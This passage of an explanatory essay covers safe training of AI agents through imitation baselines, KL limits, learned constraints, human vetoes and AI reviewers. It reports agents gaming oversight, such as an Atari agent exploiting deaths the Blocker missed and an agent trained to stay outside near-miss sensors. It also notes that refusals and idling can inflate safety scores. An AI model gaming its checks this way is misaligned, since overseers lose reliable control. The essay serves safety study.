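1. List the possible harms and set an acceptable rate for each, with separate rates for training and use. The company might accept a broken rotor once in 1,000 flights and an injury to a bystander once in a million.
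2. Divide 3 by each rate to find how many clean flights would demonstrate it. The rotor needs 3,000, which is feasible. The injury needs 3 million, which is not.
3. For harms too rare to test, limit the agent's distance from the baseline over a whole flight. Dividing the acceptable rate by the baseline's own rate gives the highest ratio to allow. If the baseline injures someone once in 10 million flights, that ratio is 10. If nobody can estimate the baseline's rate, the limit may still help, but the company shouldn't claim a numerical guarantee.
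4. Compare the agent with the baseline on each objective separately, and have people judge a sample of flights. This catches an agent that avoids every accident by never taking off.
5. Report the average, the worst 1% and the most severe events separately, with the number of flights behind each figure.
6. Keep at least one measure out of training, and decide before testing what result would be unacceptable.

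The last step matters because a safety measure can stop tracking safety once an agent is trained on it. Near misses, for instance, are much more common than crashes, so they can serve as a substitute when crashes are too rare to count. In human flying the two probably rise and fall together. But an agent trained to avoid near misses might learn to stay just outside the distance at which the sensor records one, without crashing any less often. *Embedded Agency* calls this kind of failure causal Goodhart and compares it to carrying an umbrella in the hope of making it rain. If near misses fall during training but crashes in the simulator do not, the company should stop using near misses as evidence of safety.

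## Why baselines are hard to build for broad domains

A company that inspects power lines can record its pilots doing almost everything its helicopter must do. Nobody can do the same for a household robot or an agent that operates a computer, because their tasks and dangers are too varied to list. Even a small change in the task can make a baseline policy useless.

### Drivers who only ever turned

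Suppose every driver recorded at a junction turned left or right, and the agent now has to go straight. A baseline trained on these recordings assigns zero probability to going straight, and an agent that always goes straight assigns zero probability to turning. The KL divergence between the two policies is therefore infinite in either order, and any finite limit on it rules out the new task. Yet much of the drivers' behavior, such as keeping their distance from other cars, would be just as useful when going straight.

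Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, try to learn the shared constraints without the routes. They assume that the demonstrators had different, unknown rewards but all obeyed the same constraints. Their method, CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), has three steps:

1. It describes each demonstrator by the average totals of some chosen features, such as the number of seconds per trip spent close to another car.
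2. It permits any policy whose totals match a mixture of the demonstrators' totals.
3. Among the permitted policies, it looks for the one that earns the most under the new reward.

CoCoRL assumes that every hidden constraint cost is a weighted sum of the features. If two policies keep such a sum under a limit, any mixture of them does too. For example, one driver might average 2 seconds close to another car and 6 seconds above 50 km/h, while a second averages 4 and 0. The hidden rule might be that twice the close seconds plus the fast seconds can't exceed 10, in which case the drivers score 10 and 8. A new policy that averages 3 and 3 is an equal mixture of the two and scores 9, so CoCoRL can permit it without access to the rule. It would reject a policy that averages 1 and 1, which scores 3, because that isn't a mixture of the two drivers. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set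 of policies is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions.

One experiment tested CoCoRL at a simulated four-way junction. The demonstrators were programs with various routes and driving styles, all optimized under the same constraints. With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL earned high rewards without breaking the constraints. An idealized imitator, which could reuse any demonstrator's exact policy, earned much lower rewards when it had to go straight after seeing only turns. The imitator stayed safe until the surrounding drivers changed from defensive to aggressive. Its copied policies then broke the constraints, while CoCoRL searched for a new policy that still met its limits on the features.

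CoCoRL's safety record is inflated because the search sometimes failed to find a permitted policy. The car then stood still before the junction, which counted as safe but earned no reward. The method also needs every demonstrator to be safe, and it needs features that describe safety without determining the route. If the constraints covered a feature that recorded going straight, no mixture of left and right turns would match a policy that goes straight. Estimating each demonstrator's feature totals also takes a lot of data. With ten features, three hidden constraints, 200 demonstrators and a discount factor of 0.9, the theorem requires about 47,000 recorded trips per demonstrator to keep violations below 0.1 with 95% confidence.

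One alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would make the demonstrations optimal. But a reward can't express every constraint. Suppose a bus lane is faster and drivers may use it on at most three trips in ten, so the best legal policy uses it on exactly three in ten. That mixture is optimal under a reward only if both lanes are equally good, and then using the bus lane on every trip is optimal too. At the simulated junction, agents trained this way usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars. These violations were much more common on the new task, probably because the learned penalty was the wrong size for the new reward, like the fixed fine for the self-driving car.

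In *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025), the agent maximizes reward while keeping KL(demonstrator‖agent) under a limit, without inferring constraints. This is reasonable in the paper's marble maze, where the demonstrators do the same task as the agent almost optimally, but it doesn't separate the demonstrators' safety rules from the task.

Safe demonstrations also don't show how close to danger an agent can safely get. *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) adds bad examples, meaning actions after which failure is inevitable, such as accelerating when it is too late to brake. A neural network learns limits on the action in each situation, so that good examples satisfy all the limits and bad ones break at least one. If the agent proposes an acceleration of 3 and the learned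 limit is 1, the program uses 1. Bad examples are easy to collect in a simulator but expensive to collect elsewhere. Pham and colleagues cite an earlier project that collected them by deliberately crashing a drone into nearby objects.

### What the demonstrator could see

A baseline can also fail on the task the demonstrator performed. Suppose a driver can see into a side street that the car's camera misses. On one trip in ten, another car is coming and the driver brakes. The camera image is the same on all ten trips, so a baseline cloned from the driver can at best learn to brake with probability 0.1. It then fails to brake on 90% of the trips where another car is coming. Braking every time would be safer, but KL(agent‖baseline) would be ln 10, or 2.3 nats, on each trip. A tight KL budget would therefore rule out the safe policy. More recordings don't help, because they only make the estimate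 of 0.1 more precise.

Researchers call this difference in information the imitation gap. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) first isolated it in a small maze. The demonstrator always knew where the goal was and went straight to it, while the imitator could see only nearby squares. The imitator never learned to search because the demonstrator never had to search. When both had the same restricted view, cloning worked well.

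Grislain and colleagues then trained driving policies on about 153,000 scenes from the Waymo recordings, with various restrictions on what each agent could see. Some agents only imitated the human driver. Others also trained in simulation with a penalty of 1 for each step in a collision or off the road. The table gives the percentage of 44,097 test scenes with at least one collision or off-road event, averaged over three training runs.

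| What the agent could see | Collisions, cloning | Collisions, cloning and reward | Off-road, cloning | Off-road, cloning and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything recorded | 22.2 | 21.2 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Everything, with errors in its own position | 22.3 | 20.9 | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| Other vehicles hidden 70% of the time | 23.0 | 21.7 | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| 6 metres in every direction | 23.5 | 22.7 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
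| 4 metres in every direction | 24.3 | 24.3 | 7.2 | 4.3 |
| 4 metres, within a 120-degree wedge | 25.2 | 24.7 | 8.3 | 7.0 |

Grislain and colleagues consider the imitation gap a key reason why adding a reward helps. Their maze results support this, but their driving results are less clear. Restricting the clone's view to 4 metres, which a car covers in 0.3 seconds at 50 km/h, raised its collision rate by only two or three percentage points. The clone with the full view already collided in 22% of scenes, so most of the failures probably had causes other than the imitation gap. Covariate shift is a likely one, and training in simulation reduces that too.

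The results with the narrowest field of view are the best evidence that safety can require driving differently from the human. Adding the reward cut the share of time steps spent in a collision from 5.7% to 3.7%, while the agent's average deviation from the recorded path grew by about 10%. The agents trained with the reward braked hard when something entered their view, whereas the human drivers had seen it earlier and slowed smoothly.

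### Copying a human veto

Someone who can't demonstrate a task may still recognize a dangerous action. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues used this ability to protect agents learning three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, a person watched the agent play in slow motion, blocked any action that would lead to a catastrophe, and substituted a safe one. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and replaced the person. The agent also lost reward for each blocked action.

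The researchers defined a catastrophe in Pong as moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders as shooting the agent's own barriers. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games without stopping the agent from playing well. In Road Runner, a catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, which could happen in many more ways. The Blocker cut deaths fifty-fold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, but at that rate an agent that trains for 10 million frames still dies about 1,000 times.

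An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker failed badly. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat the first level and collect more points, so the agent was rewarded for finding deaths that the Blocker missed. After 16 million frames, it learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen until the Coyote killed it, and the death rate rose almost to the level seen without oversight. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the Blocker missed these deaths because the position looked too unlike its training images. They spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human labels for the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

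The veto also had to stay in place permanently. When Saunders and colleagues replaced it with a large penalty for catastrophes, the agents never stopped causing them. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action fluctuated between one in a billion and 0.3 as training continued. The researchers attribute this to forgetting, since an agent that avoids a mistake for long enough stops receiving reminders that the mistake is bad.

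They estimate the human labour needed to train a Blocker as

time = seconds per decision × frames per attempted catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong, this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames. Collecting the same 120 examples at that rate would take about 110 days. This makes it harder to combine a veto with an imitated baseline, because an agent that starts from careful behaviour provides few examples of what to block.

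Robots can cause harm in many more ways than Atari characters can. *SafeVLA-Bench* checks for eight kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as pressing with more than 200 newtons or tilting a held object by more than 15 degrees. In simulated kitchens, 38–56% of each policy's successful runs broke at least one rule that applied to the task. The list still leaves out burns, actual spills and getting too close to a person.

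*ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) covers scenes in which a robot's movement could injure someone, including through fire, electricity, water or a fall. Safety training cut one model's rate of unsafe actions from 98.9% to 9.7%, but it worked much better against some dangers than others. The remaining rate ranged from 0.5% in scenes with a hand to 18% in scenes with a risk of falling. The same test rated eight other robot models unsafe in 96–100% of cases, but it counts almost any movement as unsafe, so a robot would fail even for pulling its arm away from the person and would pass if it were switched off.

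Tayal and Nambi try to extend the list of dangers automatically. Their program looks for cases where a safe image scored as more dangerous than an unsafe one on its safety questions, then uses a larger model to write a question that would separate them. This can find a missing question only if the images already include the danger and someone has labelled it.

### Whose behaviour the recordings contain

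Engineers building a baseline for a helicopter can choose a careful pilot to imitate, but a language model first learns to imitate everyone whose writing is in its training data, including people nobody would choose as a standard of safety. Saunders and colleagues mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that reproduced thousands of offensive tweets before the company took it down.

Developers can filter harmful examples out of the training data, but under a KL limit this offers less protection than one might expect. Suppose the baseline would give a harmful reply 1% of the time, and filtering removes 95% of the harmful examples, which lowers the probability to about 0.05%. A policy that always gives the harmful reply would then diverge from the baseline by about 7.6 nats instead of 4.6, so the filter adds only 3 nats. A filter that deletes every conversation in which someone asks for help with a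 crime also deletes the good refusals, so the baseline has to extrapolate how a sensible person would respond.

Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, show how much a small gap can matter. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to operate a desktop computer from screenshots, using 2,740 recorded runs:

- 2,199 successful runs of ordinary tasks
- 460 runs that avoided a planted hazard, such as a fake website, and still completed the task
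- 81 refusals of harmful requests or of tasks with no safe way to finish

The ordinary runs came from another AI model, Qwen3.7-Plus, which was skilled but very unsafe. It completed 73% of the tasks in OSWorld, a standard test of computer use, but avoided only 5% of the attacks in OS-BLIND, which tests whether an agent causes harm when ordinary instructions lead it into a risky situation.

| Training | OSWorld tasks completed | OS-BLIND attacks avoided |
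|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary runs only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary and hazard runs | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary runs and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| All three | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| All three, then reinforcement learning | 54.2% | 64.3% |

Imitating successful work made the agent more capable but hardly any safer. The 81 recordings of refusals, 3% of the total, accounted for most of the improvement in safety. But the avoidance rate overstates the value of refusals, because an agent that fails or refuses every task also avoids every attack. When Kang and colleagues replaced the hazard runs with extra refusals, the avoidance rate stayed about the same but task completion fell to 43.2%.

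The last row is one of the few direct comparisons of safety before and after reinforcement learning in a computer-using agent. The reward counted only task completion, and the training objective had no penalty for deviating from the imitated policy. Completion rose by 4.5 points and avoidance fell by 2 points. The loss was small, but the training was brief, so the result doesn't show whether the agent would remain cautious over a much longer run. Even before reinforcement learning, a third of the attacks succeeded.

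Reinforcement learning can also correct an imitated policy's mistakes. In *UltraCUA* (2025), it raised a computer-using agent's success rate from 27.0% to 28.9% and cut failed tool calls from 122 to 66. Those failures were technical, though, and a tool call that runs without error can still delete the wrong file.

### Tasks beyond the demonstrators

Developers often want an agent to outperform its demonstrators, and a tight limit prevents this. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), a robot policy trained by imitation succeeded in 43.4% of attempts at four real-world tasks. After reinforcement learning, it succeeded in 75.1%. Sorting the attempts into successes and failures, as for rare disasters, gives the smallest divergence that could produce this improvement:

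0.751 × ln(0.751/0.434) + 0.249 × ln(0.249/0.566) ≈ 0.21 nats.

Any KL budget below 0.21 nats would have ruled out the result. But a budget of 0.21 nats would also let the probability of a disaster rise from one in a million attempts under the baseline to about 2.3%.

The conflict between allowing success and preventing disaster is worse when people can hardly do the task. If the baseline succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and the designers want 90% success, the agent needs a KL divergence from the baseline of at least 8 nats. That is enough to raise the probability of a disaster from one in a million to about 62%. Limiting the ratio of the agent's probabilities to the baseline's to 9,000 permits the same success rate and keeps the probability of disaster below 1%, provided that the agent succeeds in ways the demonstrators occasionally did. If nobody has ever succeeded, a cloned baseline may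 rule out the right approach.

Human vetoes are more promising here, because the overseers in the Atari experiments didn't need to play well. But Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose catastrophes that a person could see coming and prevent at the last moment. In Pong, an agent may lose a point because of a mistake it made hundreds of frames earlier. An overseer who doesn't understand the agent's strategy is unlikely to spot that mistake in time, and a network trained to imitate the overseer won't learn to spot it either.

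### What might help

More varied demonstrations work well for gaps that somebody has noticed, as the 81 refusals show. *SafeVLA-Bench* reports a similar result for a robot policy, where training on pairs of runs labelled by the benchmark's own safety rules cut the share of unsafe episodes from 15.0% to 9.2%. The same rules were used for the labels and the test, so the result is weak evidence about dangers the rules don't cover. Extra recordings also can't supply information that the agent's sensors miss.

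Learned constraints are a better choice when the dangers stay the same but the task changes, as in Lindner and colleagues' junction example. They are less useful for an agent that works across many programs and websites, because nobody knows which features would describe all the relevant dangers.

Another option is to detect unfamiliar situations and watch the agent closely only in those. Saunders and colleagues suggest this to save human labour. In a game with many rooms, the overseer could rest while the agent explores familiar rooms and return when it is about to enter a new one. They add that the detector must not miss any new kind of catastrophe. Novelty is also not the same as danger, as the landing helicopter showed, so familiar rooms would still need a reliable automatic veto.

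A second AI model can review the agent's actions, but early results are weak. In *OSGuard* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 operated a computer in tasks with added risks, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview could block its actions. Unsafe completions fell from 17 of 45 runs (37.8%) to 15 (33.3%), a difference that could easily be chance. The reviewer also stopped one run that had previously succeeded safely. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

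Asking a person for help avoids some of these problems, but an agent trained by imitation may be bad at it because demonstrators seldom need to ask. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) groups asking the user with other uncommon actions, which together make up 19.9% of the actions in its data. Before reinforcement learning, the agent's average reward was 71.5% on these actions and 88.3% on common ones such as clicking and typing. After it, the averages rose to 77.9% and 92.3%, but the uncommon actions remained less reliable. The scores don't measure whether the agent asks at the right moments, which matters more for safety than whether it can ask.

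The most practical remedy may be to build a separate baseline for each narrow subtask instead of one broad one. Engineers can then choose good demonstrators, check the sensors and list the likely dangers. *SEVI* (2026) tests a narrow task, in which a real robot arm learns to insert a USB plug using demonstrations and a recovery policy. Its method averaged 15 unsafe events per three-hour training session, compared with 35 for an alternative method, SQRL, and reached a higher final success rate (83% against 68%). The robot still did something unsafe about every 12 minutes while learning this single task.

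Small risks still add up when an agent combines subtasks, and separate recordings of each subtask may not cover the transitions between them. The system also has to choose which baseline applies. If a kitchen robot selects its baseline for wiping an empty counter when there is a pan of hot oil on it, staying close to that baseline could cause the robot to knock the pan over.
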